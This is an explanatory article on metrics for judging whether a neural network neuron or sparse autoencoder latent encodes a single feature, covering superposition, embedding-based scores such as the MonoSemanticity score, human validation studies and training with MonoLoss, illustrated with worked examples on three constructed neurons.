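# Metrics for judging whether a neural network neuron encodes a single clean feature

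## What it means for a neuron to encode one feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their behavior. The single neuron is a natural place to start because, if each neuron stood for one recognizable thing, a researcher could label the neurons, follow the connections between them, and work out how the network reaches its answers. Some neurons do seem to work this way, but others respond to several things with no apparent connection, so an accurate label would have to list them all. Researchers have therefore looked for a number they can use to distinguish the two kinds.

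### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It typically multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation for that input, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. An image classifier computes activations for images, while a language model computes them for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

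A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or of French text, but there is no universally accepted definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. The second counts only properties that people understand, which is too narrow because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that chemists have not yet noticed. The third, which the paper tentatively adopts and admits is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. A newer survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds a causal condition by defining a feature as a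 structure in the network's activations that predicts a concept and also affects how the network expresses it.

A neuron that encodes one feature is usually called monosemantic, or isolated, and one that encodes several unrelated features is called polysemantic, or entangled.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, are among the field's best examples of single neurons that encode one feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They optimized images to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible (feature visualization) and reliably got curves. They examined the photographs that made the neurons fire and tested the neurons on synthetic curves. They also rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbor for the next orientation started. Finally, they read the weights leading into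 and out of the neurons and built a working copy by setting the weights by hand. They still could not rule out that a rare second kind of input also makes the neurons fire.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The same network contains a neuron, unit 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization by Olah and colleagues showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared visual property such as a pair of round shiny things above a horizontal line. Researchers have since reinterpreted some of the early vision examples, but this neuron remains the usual illustration of entanglement. Language models have similar neurons. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

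Neurons with several meanings make it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot consider separately.

Barez and colleagues' definition of entanglement requires more than a neuron firing on unrelated things. Two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and intervening on those activations must change the network's behavior for both concepts. Feature visualization addresses only the first condition, because it shows what activates the neuron but not how the neuron affects the output.

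"Unrelated" has a clear meaning in an artificial dataset where the experimenter generates the input features independently. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that there is little doubt that a neuron combining such features is entangled. Whether features are unrelated is harder to judge in real data. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects dog heads facing either way by combining a left-facing pathway with a right-facing one. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron multifaceted, meaning that it responds to several cases of one thing.

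A neuron can also look entangled because the observer has missed what its inputs share. Suppose a neuron in a language model fires for text about lenders and for text about riversides. It may be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested for this by comparing the same word with different meanings against different words with the same meaning. The shared word produced more overlap than the shared meaning in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. A reader's comment on the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives a harder, hypothetical case. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics finds a unit whose activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The researcher concludes that the unit is entangled, but it actually tracks entropy.

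### Superposition is an explanation

Researchers have observed that some neurons fire on unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Superposition is the hypothesis that this happens because the network represents more features than it has neurons. People often use the two terms interchangeably, so a measure of polysemanticity is easily mistaken for a measure of superposition.

The activations of a layer with *n* neurons are *n* numbers, which can be pictured as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Under this hypothesis, the network gives each feature a direction in that space, which corresponds to a combination of neurons. Only *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these extra directions, but doing so causes interference, where one active feature makes others look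 slightly active too. The interference is rarely bad if features are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means that the first feature is present, and a negative *h* means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because *h* is then zero, just as it is when both are absent. If each feature independently appears in one input in a hundred, this happens once in ten thousand inputs. So one dimension can represent two features almost perfectly, as long as whatever reads it can treat positive and negative values separately.

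Small networks do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained one to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1, and the next layer spreads its signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The evidence is weaker for large language models, where Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis and say that finding entangled neurons does not establish it.

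If the hypothesis is right, neurons are the wrong things to label, and researchers should look for the directions. Their main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active units drawn from a larger set. Bricken and colleagues wrote the activations **x** of a 512-neuron layer as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

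where **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction of unit *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how active that unit is. Training penalizes both the error of the reconstruction and the total activity of the units, which pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero on any given input. Their main run had 4,096 of these units, usually called latents, or eight for every neuron.

Much of the work on SAEs assumes that each latent has a single meaning. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls this the monosemanticity assumption and questions it. Latents therefore need scoring as much as neurons do, and researchers apply many of the same metrics to both. Here, "unit" means a neuron, a latent, or any other direction scored as if it were a neuron.

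### Entanglement without superposition

A neuron can be entangled, responding to several features, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The simplest cause is rotation. If two features each have their own neuron and the feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation fully recovers the original features, as Shi and colleagues show. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which creates some pressure for features to align with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues are clear that this pressure does not guarantee alignment.

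A neuron can also come to encode several features by accident during training. Random starting weights can put the features on the same neuron, and some forms of regularization (penalties that favor simple solutions) can keep them there even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Sharing a neuron between features can also lower the loss directly. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each predicts its own next token. The network has a single neuron, which either fires or stays silent. If it fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. The researchers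 had tried to eliminate entanglement by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and they used this example to explain why the neurons still mixed features.

The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives other reasons a neuron may not encode a single feature. A network may use one neuron for a weighted combination of two features that tend to occur together. The computation may also require a mixture. For example, a small network can multiply *x* by *y* by approximating (*x* + *y*)²/4 and subtracting an approximation of (*x* − *y*)²/4. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find a neuron that fires when *x* is large and also when *y* is large, and may call it entangled, although the calculation needs *x* + *y*. More speculatively, a network might represent information in a non-linear form, or memorize answers in a dense code that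 does not break down into features.

The post's author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the entanglement people see. That may well be right, but Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. A low score on a cleanness metric is therefore evidence that a neuron is mixed, but little evidence about whether the layer holds more features than neurons.

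### What a metric is for

Ranking neurons is the least demanding use of a metric. A researcher with a hundred thousand neurons and a week to study them has to choose which to look at first, and the scores only need to be in roughly the right order for that.

Comparing networks, or comparing neurons with SAE latents, requires a metric with little systematic bias. Random errors in the scores of individual units tend to average out over thousands of them, but bias does not. For example, a metric that favors units that fire rarely will favor any network full of them. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses scores for this kind of comparison and reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between how stable units are and how monosemantic they are, over 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE.

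The most demanding use of a metric is to support a claim about one particular neuron, such as that it fires only on medical text. The score must then be meaningful in absolute terms, and even a high score may not be enough. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a unit that encodes five unrelated concepts. If the metric measures how well a written description predicts the unit's activity, and the description can be any length, then listing all five concepts earns a high score. The score would accurately measure how well people can describe the unit, but it would not support the claim that the unit encodes a single concept.

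### Three constructed neurons

The metrics can be worked out by hand on a small made-up example with eight images: four birds, two cars and two plates of food. The example also has a reference embedding, a set of vectors from a separate model that serves as an outside standard of which inputs are alike. In this embedding, two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they are from the same category and 0.1 if they are not.

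| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bird 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bird 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bird 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Car 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Car 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Food 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Food 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A is isolated because it fires on every bird image and on no others. Neuron B is entangled, like the cat-and-car neuron. Its four nonzero activations have the same values as A's but occur on a different set of images, so a statistic computed only from the activation values cannot distinguish the two neurons.

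Neuron C fires on the bird images exactly as A does, and they account for 85% of its total activation, but its activation is above zero on seven of the eight images. Whether C counts as clean depends on how heavily a metric weights weak activations.

### Five answers

Researchers do not agree on what makes a neuron like A clean. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* counts five criteria in current use, observes that one unit can pass under one criterion and fail under another, and argues that only some of them define the property at all. The metrics themselves rest on five rival answers, which overlap with that list. A neuron encodes one feature if:

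- the inputs that make it fire look alike to a separate model;
- its activity is coherent by the network's own lights, with no outside standard of likeness;
- it detects one concept from a labelled set and ignores the others;
- a short written description predicts when it will fire;
- it plays one causal role, so that changing its activation changes one kind of behavior.

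## View one: a clean neuron responds to inputs that a reference embedding places together

If a neuron encodes one feature, the inputs that make it fire should share that feature and look alike. A researcher can check this by eye for a few neurons, but not for a hundred thousand, and two researchers may disagree about what counts as alike. A reference embedding makes the check fast and gives everyone the same standard. The model that produces the embedding, called the encoder, represents each image as a vector. Common encoders include CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. The likeness of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

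### Why use an outside standard

A network's own vectors are a poor standard for judging its neurons, because the neurons affect which inputs those vectors place together. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that activates strongly for both cats and cars, which brings the network's vectors for cats and cars closer together. There is no particular reason to expect a separately trained encoder to mix the same two things.

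Human labels are another outside standard, but a list of labels is finite. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of vision transformers, scores neurons against the classes of an image dataset and lists this choice as a limitation. The classes may be too coarse to reveal a neuron that detects a texture or an object part, because such features can appear in many classes. The paper suggests an embedding-based score as an independent test. An embedding needs no labels, and its similarities are graded, so a sparrow can be closer to a finch than to an ostrich.

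The drawback is that the score depends on which inputs the encoder places together. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 fire on curves of one orientation, whatever the object. An encoder that groups photographs by subject will place a bowl, a bicycle wheel and a cat's back far apart, so a curve detector will score badly even though it is among the cleanest neurons studied. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron is mixed or that the encoder ignores the feature. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) shows that the encoder's geometry can also inflate scores.

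### Correlation over all pairs

The most direct test takes every pair of images and asks whether the neuron fires on both when the encoder places them close together. Let *a*ᵢ be the neuron's activation on image *i*, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of images *i* and *j*. The co-activation of the pair is the product *c*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ, which is large only when the neuron fires strongly on both. The score is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities over all pairs:

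*r* = Σ(*c*ᵢⱼ − *c̄*)(*s*ᵢⱼ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*c*ᵢⱼ − *c̄*)² · Σ(*s*ᵢⱼ − *s̄*)²]

where *c̄* and *s̄* are the averages.

The eight example images form 28 pairs. Neuron A (birds only) scores 0.81, neuron B (birds and cars) 0.05, and neuron C (birds, plus weak responses to other images) 0.73. The order is sensible, but neuron A, a perfect bird detector, oddly scores well below 1.

Most of A's shortfall comes from images it doesn't respond to. The two cars resemble each other, and so do the two plates of food, but A is silent on all four, so these pairs combine high similarity with zero co-activation, which lowers the correlation. Leaving out those two pairs raises A's score to 0.99. No neuron could score 1 on the full set, because firing on the cars as well as the birds would produce co-activation not only for the car pair but also for every pair of a bird and a car.

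This matters more in a realistic dataset. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes of 50. Suppose an idealized encoder gives one similarity to all pairs from the same class and a lower one to all other pairs. A neuron that fires equally on every image of one class, and only on those, has a correlation of just 0.032. A neuron that fires on two unrelated classes has a correlation of 0.031. About half of the pairs on which the second neuron co-activates are mismatched, but it also covers twice as many matching pairs, and the two effects almost cancel. Real similarities are graded, so real scores will differ, but the correlation still increases with how many things a neuron covers as well as with how well it separates them. A score for cleanness should therefore leave out pairs on which the neuron does not co-activate.

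### The top few images

The simplest way to leave them out is to look only at the images that activate the neuron most. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed the Interpretability Index, which is the average similarity among a unit's top *M* images:

Index = average of *s*ᵢⱼ over all pairs among the top *M* images

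They used *M* = 5. Their printed formula divides by *M* instead of the number of pairs and includes each image's similarity to itself, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

With *M* = 4, neuron A scores 0.80 because its top four images are all birds. B's top four contain two matching pairs and four mismatched ones, so it scores (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1)/6 = 0.33. C also scores 0.80 because its top four images are the same as A's, and its weak responses to cars and food fall below the cutoff. The Index uses only the top four images, so no choice of encoder could separate A from C.

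The score also depends on *M*. With *M* = 5, A's fifth image would be one on which it does not fire, and its score would drop to 0.52. No single cutoff suits all neurons, because a dataset may contain only a handful of good examples for a neuron that detects one rare object but thousands for a neuron that detects dogs.

Klindt and colleagues tried three definitions of similarity: average color, shared class label, and LPIPS, which measures perceptual distance by comparing the internal responses to two images in a network trained to classify photographs. The definition partly determines which neurons look clean, so a neuron for the color red could score very well on average color and badly on class label. They used the Index to compare neurons with other directions in a small image classifier and found that directions from a clustering method had more coherent top images than the neurons.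 In a related prediction test, this advantage was largest for color and shrank as the definition became more abstract.

Researchers still use top-image similarity as a first filter. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) computes the average CLIP similarity of each neuron's top 20 images and passes the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer to language models for description. Ignoring weak activations does less harm when the metric is used to rank neurons this way, because a later test can catch some of the mistakes.

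### Weighting every pair by co-activation

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) avoids the cutoff by using every image in a large set and giving more weight to image pairs on which the unit fires strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to compare SAE latents with the units of the model they came from.

The calculation begins by rescaling the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

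*ã*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − min *a*) / (max *a* − min *a*)

MS is then the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by their rescaled co-activation:

MS = Σ *ã*ᵢ*ã*ⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ *ã*ᵢ*ã*ⱼ  (both sums over pairs *i* < *j*)

The Interpretability Index is the same kind of average with cruder weights. A pair has weight 1 if both images are among the top *M* and 0 otherwise.

Rescaling leaves neurons A, B and C unchanged because their activations already run from 0 to 1. All of A's co-activation comes from pairs of birds, so its MS is 0.80. B's co-activations total 4.31, but only 1.43 of that comes from matching pairs, and its MS is 0.33.

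C scores 0.57, between the other two. Most of its activation comes from birds, but a third of its co-activation falls on mismatched pairs, because each of its three weak activations of 0.2 is paired with four strong bird activations. MS is therefore quite sensitive to weak activations that occur on many images. This sensitivity is useful if those activations carry information that the rest of the network uses, but it is a flaw if they are noise, and MS can't be used to tell which is the case.

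The formula needs only activations and an embedding, so it also applies outside vision. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) replaces images with the items a system recommends and measures their similarity using item vectors learned by another algorithm. "Alike" changes meaning again here, because two items can be close in such a space without looking or sounding similar.

### What to divide by

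The weighted sum of similarities becomes an average only after division by the total weight. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead divides by the number of pairs, *N*(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of images and each pair counts in both orders. The effect on the example is large:

| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
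| Correlation over all pairs | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Mean similarity of top four images | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| MS, divided by total co-activation | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| MS, divided by number of pairs | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Dividing by the number of pairs gives C a higher score than A, because C's additional activations add small positive terms to the sum and the denominator doesn't offset them. Firing on more images, even unrelated ones, can therefore raise a neuron's score as long as their similarities are positive.

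The published version divides by total co-activation, as does the pairwise algorithm that *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Pach and colleagues. The reported scores fit only this version. A latent that fires on 2% of images co-activates on about 0.04% of pairs, so dividing by the number of pairs would keep its score below about 0.0004, but the best latents in the preprint score between 0.57 and 1.00. The preprint's formula, which divides by the number of pairs, is almost certainly a write-up error, but anyone who implements it as printed will mostly measure how often a unit fires.

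### Negative activations and the floor under the score

If a unit's activations are nearly equal on all images, every pair has nearly the same weight, so its MS is close to the average similarity in the dataset. That average is 0.30 for the eight example images, so B's score of 0.33 is barely higher than that of a unit with no preference.

Rescaling can lower a clean neuron's MS when some of its activations are negative. Suppose that neuron A had an activation of −1 on the second food image and was otherwise unchanged. Rescaling would turn −1, now the lowest activation, into 0 and turn the old zeros, on the cars and the other food image, into 0.5. A's MS would fall from 0.80 to 0.43, although A still fires on the same birds. Setting negative activations to zero before scoring would restore the MS to 0.80, and the negative side could be scored as a separate response.

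This affects the paper's main comparison. The "original neurons" that Pach and colleagues scored are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers of a vision model, or of its final output. Unlike the hidden units of a ReLU network, these coordinates can be positive or negative. In the last layer of a CLIP model, the best original neuron had an MS of 0.01, while the best latent of an equally wide SAE reached 0.82. About 90% of that SAE's latents scored higher than the original neurons.

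In the preprint's appendix, the original units in that layer have an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. It is unlikely that 768 units are so nearly equal in how clean they are. More likely, rescaling placed a typical image near the middle of each unit's range, which gave every pair of images a substantial weight and made every unit's score close to the dataset's average similarity. SAE latents avoid this problem because they are zero on most images. They may well be cleaner than the original units, but part of the gap in scores comes from comparing sparse, nonnegative units with dense ones that take both positive and negative values.

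The floor also depends on the encoder. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 for their main results. When they used CLIP instead, the original units averaged 0.48, and the average for one SAE's latents rose from 0.23 to 0.62. An MS of 0.5 would therefore be high with DINOv2 but close to the floor with CLIP. An individual score is hard to interpret without knowing the average similarity of the whole image set.

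Units that seldom fire have an advantage on this metric. When Pach and colleagues allowed an SAE only one active latent per image, its latents scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.07 when they allowed 50. The higher score may reflect cleaner latents, but the sparser SAE also captured much less of what the layer represents, recovering 31% of the variance in the original activations compared with 75% for the denser one.

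### Distinguishing two concepts from a blur

Average similarity can be low because the top images form two tight groups, like cats and cars, or because they have little in common. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used separate measures for these cases in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*.

Dreyer and colleagues' clarity measure is the average pairwise similarity of a neuron's top images, so on whole images it is equivalent to the Interpretability Index. However, they estimated which parts of each image contributed to the neuron's activation and cropped away the rest before passing the image to the encoder. They did this because background such as sky, branches or water can make two bird pictures look less alike than they should. For vision transformers, where their usual method was not available, they used a rougher approximation.

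Their polysemanticity measure starts by splitting the top images into two clusters with a standard clustering algorithm. It adds up the vectors in each cluster and compares the two sums:

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity(sum of cluster 1, sum of cluster 2)

For neuron B, the clusters are birds and cars. Each cluster's sum has a squared length of 3.6, and the dot product of the two sums is 0.4, so their cosine similarity is 0.11 and the polysemanticity is 0.89. For A, the algorithm has to split four equally similar birds. If it puts two in each cluster, the polysemanticity is 0.11. C gets the same result as A because this measure also uses only the top images.

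Adding up the vectors makes a difference with more images, because peculiarities of single images tend to cancel while a shared theme accumulates. Consider three neurons with 30 top images each, where similar images again have a similarity of 0.8 and dissimilar ones 0.1, and the clusters are of equal size:

| Top 30 images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| All similar | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Two groups of 15 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
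| No two similar | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The neuron with no similar images has the lowest clarity but not the highest polysemanticity. If we ranked the three neurons by clarity alone, it would seem the most entangled, but it may encode something abstract that the encoder does not capture. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is low for very abstract concepts whose examples seem unrelated at first glance.

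Dreyer and colleagues used these measures to compare whole networks. ResNets, which use ReLUs, had clearer units than vision transformers, which often don't. They suggest that a ReLU ties a high activation to one pattern in the input, while other designs let a network superimpose several concepts on one unit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the units of one network clearer but also more redundant. Training with a penalty on total activity improved every measure they tested.

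### Do people agree with the scores?

Pach and colleagues tested MS against human judgment with 1,000 questions. For each question, people saw two grids of 16 images, the top images of two units, and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The 71 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

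People chose the unit with the higher MS 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This figure weights every size of gap between the two scores equally, but agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. Using CLIP instead of DINOv2 to compute the scores gave similar agreement on the same questions.

Large gaps in MS are uncommon. In a typical SAE from the study, the latents had an average MS of 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two latents chosen at random will usually differ by about 0.2. Agreement was around 70% for gaps of that size. MS can therefore separate the best units in a layer from the worst, but it is a weak guide to which of two middling units is cleaner.

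The question people answered was also very close to the definition of the score. They judged how similar the top 16 images were, which tests whether similarity as measured by DINOv2 matches their own judgments. They did not see images that activated the unit weakly, so a person comparing neurons A and C would see the same birds twice. The study therefore offers little support for using the whole range of activations, which is what distinguishes MS from top-image similarity.

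Klindt and colleagues used human data from an earlier experiment in which people looked at the images that most and least activate a neuron and guessed which of two new images would also activate it. They modeled a participant as picking whichever new image is closest, by LPIPS, to any of the neuron's nine top images. The model's choices matched the human ones with an AUC (area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of up to 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet, but agreement was worse in later layers. Klindt and colleagues called the metric a good first proxy and restricted the rest of their analysis to an early layer. Later layers tend to respond to whole objects, and LPIPS may not capture what two differently posed dogs have in common. The test supports the Index only indirectly, because it evaluates the similarity measure and not the Index's ranking of neurons.

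For SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people through Mechanical Turk and ran a separate study for each measure. The scores for clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity of two neurons all had correlations above 0.74 with human ratings. Newer and more capable versions of CLIP matched people better. Participants also had to pick the odd one out of three concepts, and the computed measures often did better than they did. This may be due more to careless answers than to the quality of the measures, since, as the team points out, Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing quickly.

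All three studies support the idea that an encoder can replace a person in judging a neuron's top images. None used neurons whose true features were known in advance. Top images can mislead a person in the same way that they can skew a metric, so agreement between the two cannot show that a neuron encodes only one feature.

### Computing MS in one pass

Computing MS directly means comparing every pair of images, and 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a shortcut that gives exactly the same answer. Let **h**ᵢ be the encoder's vector for image *i*, scaled to length 1, so that *s*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ. The algorithm goes through the images once and keeps three running totals for each unit:

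- *u* = Σ *ã*ᵢ, the sum of the activations;
- *v* = Σ *ã*ᵢ², the sum of their squares;
- **w** = Σ *ã*ᵢ**h**ᵢ, the sum of the image vectors, each multiplied by its activation.

Squaring *u* produces every co-activation twice, plus the squares of the individual activations, so *u*² − *v* is twice the total co-activation. In the same way, the squared length of **w** contains every weighted similarity twice, plus the squares again, because each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. Therefore

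MS = (|**w**|² − *v*) / (*u*² − *v*)

For neuron C, *u* = 4.0, *v* = 3.06 and |**w**|² = 10.44, which gives 7.38/12.94 = 0.57, as before. Dreyer and colleagues used the same identity, with equal weights, to compute clarity.

On a set of 50,000 images, the shortcut reduced the time needed to compute MS from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds. This made it practical to compute MS at every training step, and so to train networks to increase it.

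### When the score becomes the target

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added a term called MonoLoss to the training loss, equal to 1 minus the average MS of the active units in each batch of images. They trained SAEs with and without MonoLoss on three vision encoders, using four SAE designs.

MS rose in almost every case, as expected, since the training rewarded it. Reconstruction usually got only slightly worse. For one design on CLIP, average MS rose from 0.36 to 0.51, while the share of variance that the SAE recovered fell from 78.6% to 78.1%. For the same design on a vision transformer trained with labels, MS rose from 0.14 to 0.42, and recovered variance fell from 67.8% to 64.5%.

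Class purity is the fraction of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. It is a more informative measure because the training did not directly reward it. It rose in all 12 combinations of encoder and SAE design, though some of the gains were tiny. The largest gain was from 0.152 to 0.723, on the transformer trained with labels, where class structure may have been unusually easy to recover.

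Purity is not fully independent evidence, however, because a latent can raise both scores by firing on fewer images. MS does not measure coverage. If neuron A fired on only two of the four birds, its MS would still be 0.80, and a unit that fires on two near-duplicate photographs scores close to 1. This may be how the widest SAEs in Pach and colleagues' study produced latents with an MS of 1.00, since a set of close-up koala photographs reached only 0.9. High purity also requires a latent to fire on few images. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images per class, so a latent with a purity of 0.723 can fire on at most 69 of the 50,000 images, while one with a purity of 0.152 can fire on as many as 328. A perfectly clean detector for dogs in general, which covers more than a hundred ImageNet classes, would have a purity below 0.01.

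Signs of this appeared when Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used MonoLoss to fine-tune image classifiers. When they applied it directly to the last layer, the network overfit to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, and they had to add an extra layer to avoid this. In one comparison of neurons with the same MS rank, the neuron from ordinary fine-tuning activated positively on 2,837 images and the one from fine-tuning with MonoLoss on only 73. The images for the second neuron looked much more alike, even those that activated it most weakly. The second neuron could be a cleaner detector of the same kind of thing, or a detector of something much narrower.

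Classification accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, by up to 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet, and most of the SAEs still reconstructed their inputs nearly as well as before. These results rule out the simplest way to game the score, which is to make units coherent by discarding most of the information, but they do not show that each unit now encodes one feature.

A high MS is some evidence of a clean unit if the network wasn't trained to raise the score, because nothing in ordinary training pushes a unit to match similarity as DINOv2 or CLIP measures it. Once a network has been trained on MS, a high score mainly confirms that the optimization worked, and training can raise the score by exploiting the encoder's blind spots. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues note that the score depends on the quality of the encoder and propose combining several. A stricter test would score the trained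 units with an encoder not used in training and report how many images each unit fires on alongside its score.

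## Measures that use only the network's own activity

A score like MS depends on how the encoder arranges its vectors. In some encoders, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated images have similar vectors. This is called anisotropy. Filus and Pokuciński, in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured it as the average cosine similarity between images. The average was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The MS scores they computed for SAE latents were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

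This is not evidence that CLIP's latents are the cleanest, because a higher average similarity raises the baseline for MS. A simple partial fix is to subtract the average vector from every image's vector before comparing them. That would bring the average similarity close to zero, but the encoder's vectors would still determine which images count as alike. Several measures avoid this problem by using only the network's own activations and weights.

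### Comparing images by the units they activate

Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score replaces the encoder with the other units in the layer. It borrows from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed in 1977 that two things seem more alike the more features they share and the fewer features only one of them has. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count a unit as active on an image if its activation is above its own average on the training data, and as inactive otherwise.
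2. Describe each image by the set of units that are active on it.
3. Take the images that activate the unit being scored. For each pair of them, divide the number of units active on both images by the number active on at least one.
4. Average the result over the pairs, or over a random sample of up to 1,000.

If *S*ᵢ is the set of units active on image *i*, the third step computes

overlap = |*S*ᵢ ∩ *S*ⱼ| / |*S*ᵢ ∪ *S*ⱼ|

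which is also known as the Jaccard index. Tversky's general formula can give different weights to the features that only the first or only the second item has, but Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1.

Suppose a layer contains neurons A, B and C, a car detector D and a food detector E. A and B each have an average activation of 0.425, and C has an average of 0.5. C's weak activations of 0.2 fall below its threshold, so C counts as active on the same images as A.

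| Images | Active units |
|---|---|
| Birds 1 and 2 | A, B, C |
| Birds 3 and 4 | A, C |
| Cars 1 and 2 | B, D |
| Food 1 and 2 | E |

Neuron A is active on the four birds, which form six pairs. Two of the pairs have identical sets, and the other four share two units out of three, so A scores (2 × 1 + 4 × ⅔)/6 = 0.78. C gets the same score. B is active on two birds and two cars. The bird pair and the car pair each have identical sets, but the four pairs of a bird and a car share only one unit out of four, B, so B scores (2 × 1 + 4 × ¼)/6 = 0.50.

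The score correctly ranks B last. It rates C at least as clean as A because the threshold discards weak activations before the comparison, whereas MS penalizes C heavily.

### Testing the Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński trained 54 SAEs on features of DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, using a set of photographs from 100 classes. The SAEs varied in design, in width and in *K*, the number of latents active per image, which was 10, 32 or 64. (In one of the two designs, *K* was an average over a batch of images.)

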